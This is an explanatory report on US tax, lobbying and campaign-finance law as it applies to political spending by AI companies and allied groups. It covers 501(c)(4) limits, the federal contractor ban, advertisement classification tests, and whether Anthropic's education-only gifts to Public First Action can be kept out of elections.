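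The choice of test could matter a great deal to the AI networks. Public First Action's transfer of nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026 equals about an eighth of the $80 million that the group and its PACs said they had raised. That is comfortable under a 49% limit and illegal under a limit of zero. Under the IRS's test it is hard to say. In older cases about charities' lobbying, courts accepted less than 5% as insubstantial and rejected shares of 16% to 20%. (The comparison is rough, since it sets one quarter's transfer against fundraising that includes the PACs' own receipts.)

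Under a stricter limit, Public First Action and Build American AI could still lobby and advertise about policy, but donors who wanted to finance campaigns would have to give to a super PAC under their own names. There is little sign of a stricter limit for now. At a hearing in May 2026, the government asked the court not to adopt a bright-line test for what counts as campaigning, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2026). Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* points out that the 2025 ruling binds the IRS only in Freedom Path's case, while the spending rider prevents the agency from setting the standard for everyone else. Campaign Legal Center and CREW add that the IRS stopped enforcing the limit after a political backlash in 2013 and has not resumed. The 50% reading is therefore probably safe in practice, though more because nobody enforces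 a stricter one than because the law supports it.

### What a company may deduct

Companies can normally deduct advertising and professional fees as business expenses, but section 162(e) of the tax code denies the deduction for four kinds of spending: influencing legislation; taking part in candidate campaigns; trying to sway the public on elections, legislation or referendums; and contacting the most senior executive officials to influence their decisions. Those officials are the president, the vice president, White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies, and a few others. The under secretary of commerce is generally not one of them, so a company can usually deduct the cost of the export-control meeting even though it must report the meeting as lobbying.

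Section 162(e) covers more appeals to the public than the rules for charities do, because it does not require a call to action. An advertisement that criticizes a preemption bill without asking viewers to do anything may count as education when a charity pays for it, but a company cannot deduct the cost of the same advertisement. Advertising on general economic or social subjects stays deductible, so a company can deduct an advertisement saying that AI should be safe or that America should lead in AI, but not one saying that Congress should pass a particular bill to achieve either goal.

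Since 2026 a corporation can deduct only the part of its total charitable giving that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, up to a ceiling of 10%. A company with $1 billion in taxable income could not deduct any of a $1 million gift if it gave less than $9 million elsewhere. A company also loses the deduction if the charity lobbies on matters of direct financial interest to the company's business and a principal purpose of the gift was to get a deduction that the company would have been denied if it had done the lobbying itself.

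Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not charitable contributions for tax purposes. A company may be able to deduct one as a business expense, but not the share that pays for lobbying, campaigning or appeals to the public about legislation. Whether Anthropic could deduct its $40 million would depend partly on how Public First Action spends it. Any part spent on advertisements about bills would not be deductible, even if none of the money went to elections.

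### What lobbying reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby above certain thresholds to register and file quarterly reports with Congress. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work for that employer or client over three months. An organization with such an employee must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register once its lobbying income from one client exceeds $3,500 in a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and are due to be adjusted in 2029.

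The 20% rule lets a chief executive meet senators regularly without becoming a lobbyist. If the company has registered for other reasons, it must still include the cost of that time in the lobbying total it reports. Each report gives this total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, along with the issues, the lobbyists' names, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. It does not describe what anyone said in a meeting.

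Lobbying totals leave out advertising because of how Congress defined a lobbying contact. The term covers communications to members of Congress, their staff and a long list of executive officials, but excludes anything a company says in a speech, a publication or the mass media. Preparation for meetings counts, so the totals include the cost of writing a policy paper to hand to senators. They don't include a national advertising campaign about a bill, or normally a donation to a nonprofit that runs one. The totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are therefore a reasonable measure of their access to officials but a poor measure of what they spend on influencing policy.

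Companies may estimate their lobbying expenses using the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the Lobbying Disclosure Act's. A company that does so includes its state lobbying and its appeals to the public in the total, but does not list them separately. Two companies doing the same work can therefore report quite different sums, and comparing them requires knowing which method each used.

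Congress considered requiring reports on paid grassroots campaigns in 2007, but the Senate removed the proposal from its ethics bill. Opponents argued that it would burden ordinary citizens' right to petition the government. Supporters said it targeted the professionals companies hire to generate calls and letters. Some states, including New York and Washington, require reports on grassroots lobbying, so a campaign about a state AI bill can leave more of a record than one about a federal bill.

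The Lobbying Disclosure Act also requires a coalition or nonprofit that registers to name any organization that gives it more than $5,000 in a quarter for lobbying and actively takes part in planning or supervising that work. A company that gives money but leaves the decisions to the group does not have to be named.

### Who may pay for campaigns

A company cannot give directly to federal candidates, but it can set up a corporate PAC, pay its running costs and invite certain employees to contribute. Anthropic set up one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it plans to support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). An established corporate PAC can give a candidate $5,000 for the primary and $5,000 for the general election. A Public First committee spent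 $450,000 on Alex Bores in one month, which is 45 times those two limits combined.

Spending on that scale became possible in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that corporations may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then struck down limits on contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures, which led to the creation of super PACs. The courts reasoned that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not carry the same risk of corruption as a contribution to the candidate. They left disclosure requirements in place, so a super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year.

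A 501(c)(4) has the same freedom but can disclose less. If it pays directly for advertisements supporting a candidate, it must report the spending and name people who gave for that purpose, but not its general donors. Its donors can also stay unnamed when it gives money to a super PAC, as Public First Action did. However, under election law, a group whose "major purpose" is electing candidates must register as a political committee and disclose its donors, whatever its tax status. The FEC applies this test case by case. The IRS's primary-activity test is separate, so a group has to stay within both limits.

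### The contractor ban

Federal contractors face a stricter rule under section 30119 of title 52 of the US Code. They may not contribute, directly or indirectly, to a party, a political committee or a candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". The ban runs from the start of contract negotiations until the work is complete or the negotiations end. FEC regulations limit it to federal elections. A contractor may still have a corporate PAC, since its money comes from employees.

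The FEC applies the ban on contributions from federal contractors to super PACs. In 2017 Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder with federal contracts, agreed to pay a $34,000 penalty for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that backed Hillary Clinton. It is less settled whether the Constitution permits applying the ban this way. In *Wagner v. FEC* in 2015, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban on contributions to candidates and parties because it helps prevent officials from trading contracts for contributions. The court did not rule on contributions to super PACs, where that argument is weaker because the candidate is not supposed to control the money.

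The ban matters for AI developers because several of them sell to the government. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's refusal to fund super PACs may therefore be less of a sacrifice than it appears, if the law forbids such gifts anyway. But the ban may not cover the parent company, because the department made its agreement with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector. The FEC dismissed a complaint about a $2.5 million gift from Chevron to a Republican super PAC after finding that a subsidiary, not the parent, was the contractor.

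Whether a federal contractor may give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit is harder to determine. The law prohibits contractors from contributing to "any person for any political purpose", which is broad enough to cover money given to a nonprofit to spend on elections, but not money for education alone. A contractor therefore has good reason to bar the use of its gift in federal elections, as Anthropic did. A company unsure whether its gift is legal would normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, which protects those who follow it in good faith.

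### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC could not issue such an opinion at any point during the 2026 campaign. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to hold meetings, give advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, before Leading the Future existed, and later fell to two members. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 7, 2026, that the Senate was expected to confirm two more that evening. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that President Trump had nominated both in February, but that the nominations sat largely idle during the midterm campaign.

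Meanwhile more than 300 enforcement cases had piled up at the FEC, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff continued to publish campaign-finance reports, so figures for the AI super PACs are available. The law stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FEC can enforce it once it has a quorum again, and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. A contractor that gave to a super PAC in 2026 could therefore still face a penalty, though a quick one was unlikely.

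Confirming the two nominees, both Republicans, would not guarantee enforcement. The FEC needs four votes to act against anyone, so the nominees and the two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, would all have to agree.

### $1 million by five routes

Suppose an AI company that is not a federal contractor wants to spend $1 million to oppose weak or strict AI rules. The table shows what the law allows for each way of spending the money.

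| Route | What the $1 million may pay for | Can the company deduct it? | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own lobbyists | Unlimited contact with legislators and officials | Mostly not, except for work such as contacts with lower-ranking executive officials | Quarterly totals, issues, lobbyists' names, and the agencies and houses contacted |
| A charity | Education and research; lobbying within the charity's limits; no candidate campaigns | Yes, within the 1% and 10% limits, unless the gift is a way around the lobbying rule | The charity's annual return, including its lobbying total, but generally not the donor |
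| A 501(c)(4) | Education, issue advertising and unlimited lobbying; some campaigning | Not as a charitable gift; possibly in part as a business expense | The group's annual return, but generally not the donor |
| A super PAC | Unlimited independent spending on federal candidates | No | The donor's name, the date and the amount |
| A state ballot-measure committee | Unlimited campaigning for or against the measure | No | Generally the donor's name and the amount, in state filings |

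At the 21% corporate tax rate, a full deduction would reduce the cost of the $1 million to $790,000. That saving matters less than the differences in what the money can do. The company's control also varies by route. It directs its own lobbyists and can leave a super PAC's campaign decisions to others, while a charity must serve the public rather than its donor's business.

Federal contractors may not contribute to super PACs. They can still fund education, issue advertising and lobbying through a 501(c)(4). Federal law also allows them to fund ballot-measure campaigns, though some states have their own rules for contractors.

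Federal tax law treats voters as the legislature when they decide a ballot measure, because they are making law. An advertisement asking them to vote "yes" is therefore direct lobbying, just like a letter asking a senator to vote for a bill. A charity can pay for the advertisement within its lobbying limit, and the spending does not count toward the smaller limit on grassroots lobbying. For a 501(c)(4), spending on ballot measures normally counts as social welfare activity and does not reduce the amount it can spend on candidate campaigns.

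State law treats a ballot measure campaign as an election campaign, so a committee that raises money to persuade voters must usually register and report its donors, as a candidate's committee would. In California, a committee must register after raising $2,000 in a year, and its advertisements must generally name its three largest donors of $50,000 or more. This makes a company that funds a ballot campaign there much easier to identify than one that gives the same sum to a 501(c)(4) for advertisements about a bill in the state legislature. States may not cap contributions to ballot measure campaigns, because the Supreme Court has held that these campaigns involve no candidate who could be corrupted.

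### The European Union's broader definition

The European Union's Transparency Register comes closer to covering everything a company does to influence policy. Under a 2021 agreement among the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it covers indirect influence such as communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives, position papers, opinion polls and commissioned research, if the aim is to affect EU policy or decisions. Registration is required only for certain kinds of access, including meetings with commissioners, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register. Companies report their annual spending in broad bands, so the figures are less precise than American ones. Nonprofits that do not represent commercial interests must publish their budgets and name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total budget. These rules would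 require a group like Public First Action to name a donor of Anthropic's size, which US federal law does not.

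## When does an advertisement about AI policy become a campaign advertisement?

Whether an advertisement about AI policy counts as campaigning affects how much a 501(c)(4) may spend on it, whether a federal contractor may pay for it and whether the public can find out who paid. Under election law, the answer depends mainly on the advertisement's words, date and medium. The IRS weighs these together with the circumstances.

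### The words

The oldest test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Congress had capped what anyone could spend "relative to a clearly identified candidate". The Court found the phrase too vague because candidates, especially incumbents, are closely tied to public issues, and people discussing an issue could not tell when they had broken the law. It struck down the cap and read the related disclosure rule as covering only express advocacy, meaning words that plainly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A footnote gave examples such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat", which lawyers call the magic words.

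The FEC's regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expressly advocating* (2011), has its own list of phrases that count as express advocacy. They include "re-elect your Congressman" and, when accompanied by a list of candidates described as pro-life, "vote Pro-Life". "Vote for AI safety" above the names of candidates who favor it would presumably count too. A second part of the regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Expressly advocating*, covers advertisements without such phrases if a reasonable person could only take them as urging a candidate's election or defeat. If reasonable people could disagree about whether an advertisement encourages voting or something else, such as phoning an office, it is not express advocacy.

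Groups learned to avoid the magic words. They would attack a senator's record in October and end with "call Senator Smith" instead of telling viewers how to vote. In 2002 Congress created a category called electioneering communications for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election, and forbade corporations and unions to pay for them.

Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, challenged that ban. In 2004 it wanted to run advertisements asking people to tell Wisconsin's senators, Russ Feingold and Herb Kohl, to oppose filibusters of judicial nominees. Only Feingold was up for re-election that year. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the group. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the ban could apply only to express advocacy or its "functional equivalent", an advertisement with no reasonable interpretation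 except as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate. He refused to consider the group's intentions or the likely effect on voters. The advertisements fell outside the ban because they dealt with a pending legislative issue, did not mention an election, party or challenger, and took no position on anyone's fitness for office.

*Citizens United* ended the ban on corporate spending on independent campaign advertisements in 2010, so this test no longer determines whether a company may pay for one. The test still matters when a group plans an advertisement with a candidate, because the FEC treats a coordinated advertisement that meets it as a contribution to the candidate, at any time of year.

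### The date and the medium

Disclosure rules still apply to "electioneering communications," a category Congress created in 2002. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines one as a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate, runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state. For the November 3, 2026, election, the 60-day window opened on September 4.

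An advertisement's argument hardly matters to whether it counts as a campaign advertisement. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, gives the example of a radio advertisement in Indiana in late September with the words "Tell Senator Donnelly to vote no on Brett Kavanaugh". It concerns a Supreme Court nomination, but it counts because Donnelly was running for re-election, although it would not have counted in July.

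Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on such advertisements must report them to the FEC within 24 hours and state in the advertisement who paid. The reports name only donors who gave to fund the advertisements, according to the law firm Wiley's *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election* (2026).

A larger gap is that the regulation, in the eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, exempts everything on the internet, along with print, mail and telephone calls. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates, none of which could have been an electioneering communication. Super PACs have to report their spending anyway, but a nonprofit could post a video about a senator the day before an election and report nothing, as long as it avoided express advocacy.

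### The circumstances

Tax law has a broader test. In Revenue Ruling 2004-6, the IRS explained when a nonprofit's policy advertisement is really an attempt to influence an election. Express advocacy always is. For everything else the agency considers all the facts, and these count toward a campaign purpose:

- The advertisement identifies a candidate.
- It coincides with an election campaign.
- It targets voters in a particular election.
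- It describes the candidate's position on the issue.
- Someone has used the issue to distinguish the candidate from opponents.
- It does not belong to a continuing series of similar advertisements.

An advertisement is less likely to count as a campaign advertisement if it names a specific bill, appears just before a vote or another event that the group doesn't control, and presents the politician only as an official who can act on the matter.

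The ruling applies these factors to six invented advertisements, all of which name a candidate and appear shortly before an election. In one, a trade association criticizes a senator's record on trade and asks readers to tell him to vote for a named bill that is about to reach the Senate floor. The IRS does not consider this campaign spending. In another, a 501(c)(4) praises a senator for two past votes on hospital funding and asks readers to let the senator know they agree. The IRS considers this one campaign spending because, although a hospital bill exists, the advertisement does not name it and no vote is coming. The IRS draws the same distinction between two advertisements that criticize a governor over the death penalty. It counts the first as policy advocacy because the group runs one before every scheduled execution, and the second as campaigning because the group had never run one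 before the election and no execution is scheduled.

A nonprofit that spends money on campaigns pays tax at the corporate rate on either the amount spent or its investment income for the year, whichever is smaller. A group that spent $300,000 and had $50,000 of investment income would owe 21% of the $50,000, or $10,500. For a large group, the limit on political activity matters more. The IRS cited the ruling in its *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), which denied a group 501(c)(4) status because campaigning was its main activity. The *Freedom Path* decision has since weakened this approach.

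### One script, six versions

Suppose a 501(c)(4) puts the following script on television in the district of an imaginary House member, Representative Lee, who is running for re-election:

> AI companies test their most powerful models before release. No federal law requires outsiders to check the results. Supporters of outside testing say it would catch dangerous flaws, while opponents say it would delay useful products. Visit our website to learn more.

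Each row of the table adds one thing to the version before it.

| Added to the script | Category | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Public education | Nothing to report; a charity could run it freely |
| "The AI Testing Act would require outside checks. Congress should pass it." | Issue advocacy | A company paying for it directly could no longer deduct the cost |
| "Call Representative Lee and ask her to vote yes." | Grassroots lobbying | A charity would have to count the cost as lobbying; the IRS factors become relevant because the script names a candidate |
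| "Lee has stood up for families on AI. We need leaders like her." | Still grassroots lobbying, but nearer to campaigning | The script now gives Lee's position and praises her as a leader, so it no longer treats her only as an official with a vote |
| A broadcast date three weeks before the general election | Electioneering communication | The group must report to the FEC; the IRS would probably call it campaign spending unless a vote was close |
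| "Vote for Lee on November 3." | Express advocacy | It is a campaign advertisement in any medium and on any date; neither a charity nor a federal contractor may pay for it |

If it had run on that date, the third version would also have been an electioneering communication, even without praise for Lee. The FEC and the IRS can also classify the same advertisement differently. If the House were about to vote on the AI Testing Act, the group would still have to report the fifth version to the FEC, but it could argue that, like the trade association, it was lobbying for tax purposes. Moving that version to YouTube would remove the need for the FEC report but would not change the tax analysis.

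### What the real campaigns were

| Campaign | Who paid | Probable category | Federal election report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Josh Gottheimer, New Jersey, February 2026 | Public First Action | Grassroots lobbying | None required |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee, February 2026 | Apparently Public First Action | Campaigning in a state race | None required |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska, February 2026 | Probably Defending Our Values PAC | Campaigning in a federal race | Independent expenditures |
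| National AI standard, November 2025 | Very probably Build American AI | Issue advocacy and grassroots lobbying | None required of a nonprofit |
| Data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, 2026 | Build American AI | Issue advocacy | None required unless it names federal candidates |

The Gottheimer advertisement closely resembles the fourth version of the script. *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (Currier, 2026) reproduces the start of a New York Times report on it. The campaign cost $300,000, began on February 23 and was likely to run for several weeks. It urged people in northern New Jersey to tell Gottheimer, their Democratic representative, to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting residents against AI scams. The Times called Public First Action a "super PAC operation", but the group is a 501(c)(4), and a super PAC would have had to report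 the cost.

The campaign started 99 days before New Jersey's June 2 primary, well outside the 30-day window. It named a bill and asked for a phone call. There was also a good policy reason to choose Gottheimer, who had been named co-chair of a House commission on AI. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) describes the commission's job as drafting the Democrats' legislative agenda on AI. The hardest line to defend is "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which Transformer quoted, because it comes close to a judgment on his fitness for office. If the same advertisement ran in late October, with no congressional vote coming, it would be hard to distinguish from the hospital example.

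Blackburn is a US senator, but she was running for governor of Tennessee. The advertisements about her highlighted her work on children's online safety, according to CIO Insider. Birnbaum reported that Public First Action itself launched the campaign and described it as backing her for governor. If so, it was campaign spending for tax purposes, since the IRS test also covers state and local offices. But the FEC's categories apply only to federal candidates, so any campaign-finance report would be in Tennessee, and Blackburn's absence from the committee's federal spending records does not show who paid.

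The Ricketts advertisements praised the senator's efforts to keep advanced AI chips out of China, a subject as closely tied to policy as Gottheimer's. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $262,625 in independent expenditures supporting him, and its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* places all of it in the primary. These figures are consistent with the six-figure campaign announced in February, though they don't itemize it. An independent expenditure is express advocacy made without the candidate's cooperation, so the super PAC classified its own spending as campaigning. That made the spending reportable about three months before the primary, too early for the advertisements to count as electioneering communications.

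Build American AI's $10 million campaign was aimed at Congress. Newsio describes television, digital and social-media advertisements, and a plan to organize 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. The White House and congressional Republicans were then trying to put preemption into a must-pass spending bill, so the calls are a clear case of grassroots lobbying. Newsio attributes the campaign to the super PAC, Leading the Future, but Axios had reported that the nonprofit, Build American AI, would handle issue advertising. Whether the public can see the donors depends on which of the two ran the campaign.

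The data-center campaign is harder to assess. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that Build American AI had about $50 million on hand and planned to spend millions on advertising, research, public education and local organizing. The group said it was focusing on issues "for now" and would expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. But data centers had become a major issue in the midterms, and Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin were all electing governors. An advertisement that makes voters more favorable to data centers may help candidates who support them, even if it names no one. The election-law tests do not cover such advertising, and without a named candidate it is hard to show a campaign purpose under the IRS test. The group also launched a super PAC, Building the Future, which can name candidates.

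In July 2026 Public First Action began a $15 million project on the Republican side, including more than $7 million for advertising. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* names the four members of Congress featured in the project: Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Identical television advertisements about them could fall into different categories. Hawley was not up for election. Donalds was running for governor of Florida, so federal election law did not treat him as a candidate. Moody faced a primary on August 18, so an advertisement naming her on Florida television counted as an electioneering communication from July 19, two days after the announcement. Cotton had already won his primary, so the equivalent period for him began in September.

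### The dispute over the line

Critics think the request to phone an official is often a pretext. When the FEC wrote its rules on electioneering communications in 2002, it recorded the view of the law's sponsors that groups were evading campaign-finance law by avoiding the words listed in *Buckley*. The Supreme Court largely agreed the next year in *McConnell v. FEC*, calling the magic-words test "functionally meaningless" and noting that even candidates seldom use such words in their own advertisements. Critics also objected to the IRS's tolerance of the trade association's advertisement, warning in Tax Notes' *Attorneys Raise Concerns About Revenue Ruling on Advocacy Ads* that unlimited, anonymous and possibly tax-deductible money could pay for others like it.

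Defenders reply that officials' records matter most when voters are about to judge them, and that Congress continues to pass laws in election years. Gun Owners of America's *Comments To IRS Re*, a response to the ruling, objected that Congress sets the timing of legislative fights. It said that adding a list of legislators to lobby could make an ordinary appeal to members meet all six of the campaign factors. The ACLU (2004) asked the IRS for a bright-line rule to replace its "facts and circumstances" test. A group that cannot predict how officials will weigh the facts may decide to say nothing. Roberts took a similar position in the Wisconsin case, writing that "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor" in doubtful cases.

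The defenders' argument against a ban is strong, but it is weaker against disclosure because a group that has to name its funders can still speak. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices accepted disclosure for electioneering communications, including those that are not equivalent to express advocacy. The critics have a good case for extending that rule to online video, since there is little reason to require a report for an advertisement on cable but not for the same advertisement on YouTube. Their case for relying on the IRS test is weaker, because a group has little certainty under that test before it spends the money.

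Stricter rules could also push more of the money into advertising that has nothing to do with AI. Koltai found that ads from the two networks' super PACs often don't mention AI. One Leading the Future affiliate praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The public can trace this spending much more easily than the Gottheimer campaign, but viewers learn less about AI policy from it.

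### The European Union's political advertising rules

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages by or for political actors, and any other paid message that is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behavior, or a legislative or regulatory process. Coverage does not depend on a candidate or an election date. These advertisements must carry a label, name their sponsor, and direct viewers to a notice that gives the amount spent and the election or legislation concerned. Online advertisers may target people only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions.

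The second version of the script, which asks legislators to pass a bill, would probably be political advertising in Europe. In the United States, the group would not have to file a federal election report until the fifth version. In Europe, Build American AI's campaign for a national standard would also have needed a label and a public notice of its cost.

The broader definition has made it harder to advertise about policy issues. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, and both blamed the regulation. Meta's ban also covers advertisements on social issues. A nonprofit can no longer buy advertisements on Facebook or YouTube to tell Europeans about an AI bill, even if it is willing to name its funders.

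## Can a donation reserved for education be kept out of elections?

Anthropic says that Public First Action may not use any of Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to influence an election. The group could obey that restriction and still spend more on elections because of the gifts. They can cover education costs that the group would have paid with other money, which frees that money for elections. They can also raise the legal limit on the group's campaign spending. The size of both effects depends on the group's budget, most of which is not public.

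### What Anthropic said, and when

Before Anthropic had given anything, reporters asked whether it might pay for campaigns. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how Anthropic could get around the contractor ban by giving to the new nonprofit, which could then pass the money to super PACs. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the paper that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way" when the route is indirect. Neither Brad Carson nor a spokesperson for the group would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

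When Anthropic announced the first gift on February 12, 2026, it described Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) that would support public education about AI. It did not mention any restriction on how the gift could be used. Anthropic had also complained about the money behind opposing groups, and many readers thought it was responding with political money of its own. The headline of Birnbaum's Bloomberg report that day described the money as being for candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government described the committee supporting Alex Bores as "backed by Anthropic".

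The correction came in mid-April, when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the contractor ban. By then Texas and North Carolina had held primaries in which the allied super PACs spent heavily. In July, Anthropic restated the restriction in broader terms.

| Date | How Anthropic described the gift | Elections it ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 12 | Support for a group that does public education and promotes safeguards | None mentioned |
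| Mid-April | Exclusively for educating the public on AI policy and promoting safe AI | Federal |
| July 21 | Exclusively for the group's "public education and policy mission" | Federal, state and local, for both gifts |

Anthropic did not explain why the April and July wordings differ. It may have later extended the restrictions on the first gift to state and local races. Or those races may always have been off limits, and the spokesperson mentioned only federal elections in April because Transformer had asked about a federal ban. Public First Action apparently paid for February advertisements backing Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic's money could have funded them under the April wording, but under the July wording the money must have come from someone else.

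Even the July wording covers only the election of candidates, so the group could presumably use the money for lobbying, advertisements about bills and ballot-measure campaigns. The restriction also depends on what "influence" means. The Gottheimer advertisement was probably grassroots lobbying under the law, so Anthropic's money could probably have paid for it even though it praised him. A gift agreement could define "influence" more strictly than the law does, but Anthropic has not published its agreement.

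### How a restriction works

A restriction on a donation is normally a term in a written agreement between the donor and the group. Alliance for Justice's *How to Fund a 501(c)(4)* (2021) describes the agreement that private foundations must use. The group has to spend the grant on the purposes named in the agreement, keep records, report to the foundation and repay any money it misuses. The foundation must look into the group before giving and report the grant to the IRS. An ordinary company has none of these obligations, so it can adopt all of the terms or write a one-sentence restriction and never ask for a report.

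The group then has to track how it spends the gift. It can hold the gift in a separate bank account, or keep all its money together and record which gift paid for each expense. It also has to divide shared costs. If a policy director spends three quarters of her time on issue advertising and a quarter on a candidate's race, the restricted gift can pay at most three quarters of her salary.

A restricted gift that pays for fundraising can bring in unrestricted money, which the group may spend on elections. Alliance for Justice notes that community foundations, which are public charities, forbid 501(c)(4)s from using their grants for fundraising or partisan work. Anthropic has not said whether its agreement also forbids fundraising.

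The donor is in the best position to check compliance, if the agreement gives it the right to see records. Anthropic has a strong reason to check that its own dollars stay out of federal races, since it could be liable under the contractor ban. It has much less reason to ask what the group did with everyone else's money. Outsiders can see only some of the documents:

| Document | What it would show | Public? |
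| --- | --- | --- |
| Gift agreement | The exact restriction, its definitions and any duty to repay | No |
| The group's reports to Anthropic | What the gift paid for | No |
| The group's accounts | Which gift paid for each expense | No |
| Super PACs' FEC reports | Transfers from the group, with dates and amounts | Yes, within months |
| The group's annual tax return | Total spending, political spending and grants | Yes, usually the following year |

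If Public First Action uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension. The return will not show which expenses Anthropic's gifts paid for.

Public records can still expose a violation when a grant recipient spends more on elections than it raised from other donors. Crossroads GPS, a Republican 501(c)(4) associated with the strategist Karl Rove, gave $26.4 million in 2012 to another nonprofit, Americans for Tax Reform. Crossroads told the IRS that its grants were for social welfare, not political spending. ProPublica reported that Americans for Tax Reform raised about $31 million that year, so only $4.6 million came from other donors. But the group told the FEC that it spent $15.8 million on advertisements and mailings for or against candidates. At least $11.2 million of that had to be Crossroads' money.

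Crossroads suggested that Americans for Tax Reform might have paid for the advertisements with savings from 2011, but ProPublica found that the group had saved far too little. Marcus Owens, a former head of the IRS division that oversees tax-exempt groups, said the IRS would expect Crossroads to try to recover the money. Crossroads did not answer when ProPublica asked whether it would. The public learned this a year after the election, and only because Americans for Tax Reform had so little other income. If it had raised another $12 million elsewhere, it could have run the same advertisements without visibly breaking the restriction.

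### Substitution

An education-only donation can let a group with plenty of other income spend more on elections without breaking the restriction. Suppose a group has $18 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend $15 million on education and $3 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only.

| Millions of dollars | No gift | Gift adds to education | Gift replaces education money |
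| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education, from the gift | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Education, from other money | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Elections, from other money | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Total education | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Total spending | 18 | 38 | 38 |

In the last column, the gift pays for all the education the group had already planned, plus $5 million more, so the group moves its own $15 million from education to elections. The whole gift goes to education, and the accounts would pass any audit, but three quarters of the gift's effect is on elections. Election spending is 47% of the total, just within the limit as the tax law is usually read.

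Nonprofit lawyers consider it acceptable for a restricted grant to free up a group's other money for partisan work. Alliance for Justice recommends foundation grants to 501(c)(4)s partly for this reason, since unrestricted money is scarcer.

A gift reserved for education can free for other uses only the money the group would otherwise have spent on education. It frees nothing if the group had planned no education, if the other donors had also restricted their money to education, or if the group's leaders keep to their plans and add the new work. A donor can require the group to maintain its existing education spending, as some government grants do, but this is hard to enforce for a new group, which has no previous budget for comparison. Public First Action was about three months old when it received its first $20 million from Anthropic.

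### The 50% ceiling

Money restricted to education can also increase how much a 501(c)(4) may legally spend on elections. Suppose a group has U in unrestricted money and E restricted to education, spends all of it in one year, and must keep election spending below half of the total. Its election spending must then stay below (U + E) / 2, and it cannot exceed U, because only unrestricted money may go to elections.

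These figures are also illustrative, in millions of dollars. The last column uses the 40% of spending that Tuck and colleagues consider safe.

| U | E | Total | Ceiling at half | Ceiling at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 32 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

A group with $40 million in unrestricted money and no restricted money can spend just under $20 million on elections. If it also receives a restricted gift of $40 million, it can spend nearly all of its unrestricted $40 million on them. Each restricted dollar raises the limit on election spending by 50 cents until the limit equals the group's unrestricted money. After that, more restricted money doesn't allow more election spending, because the group has no unrestricted money left to spend.

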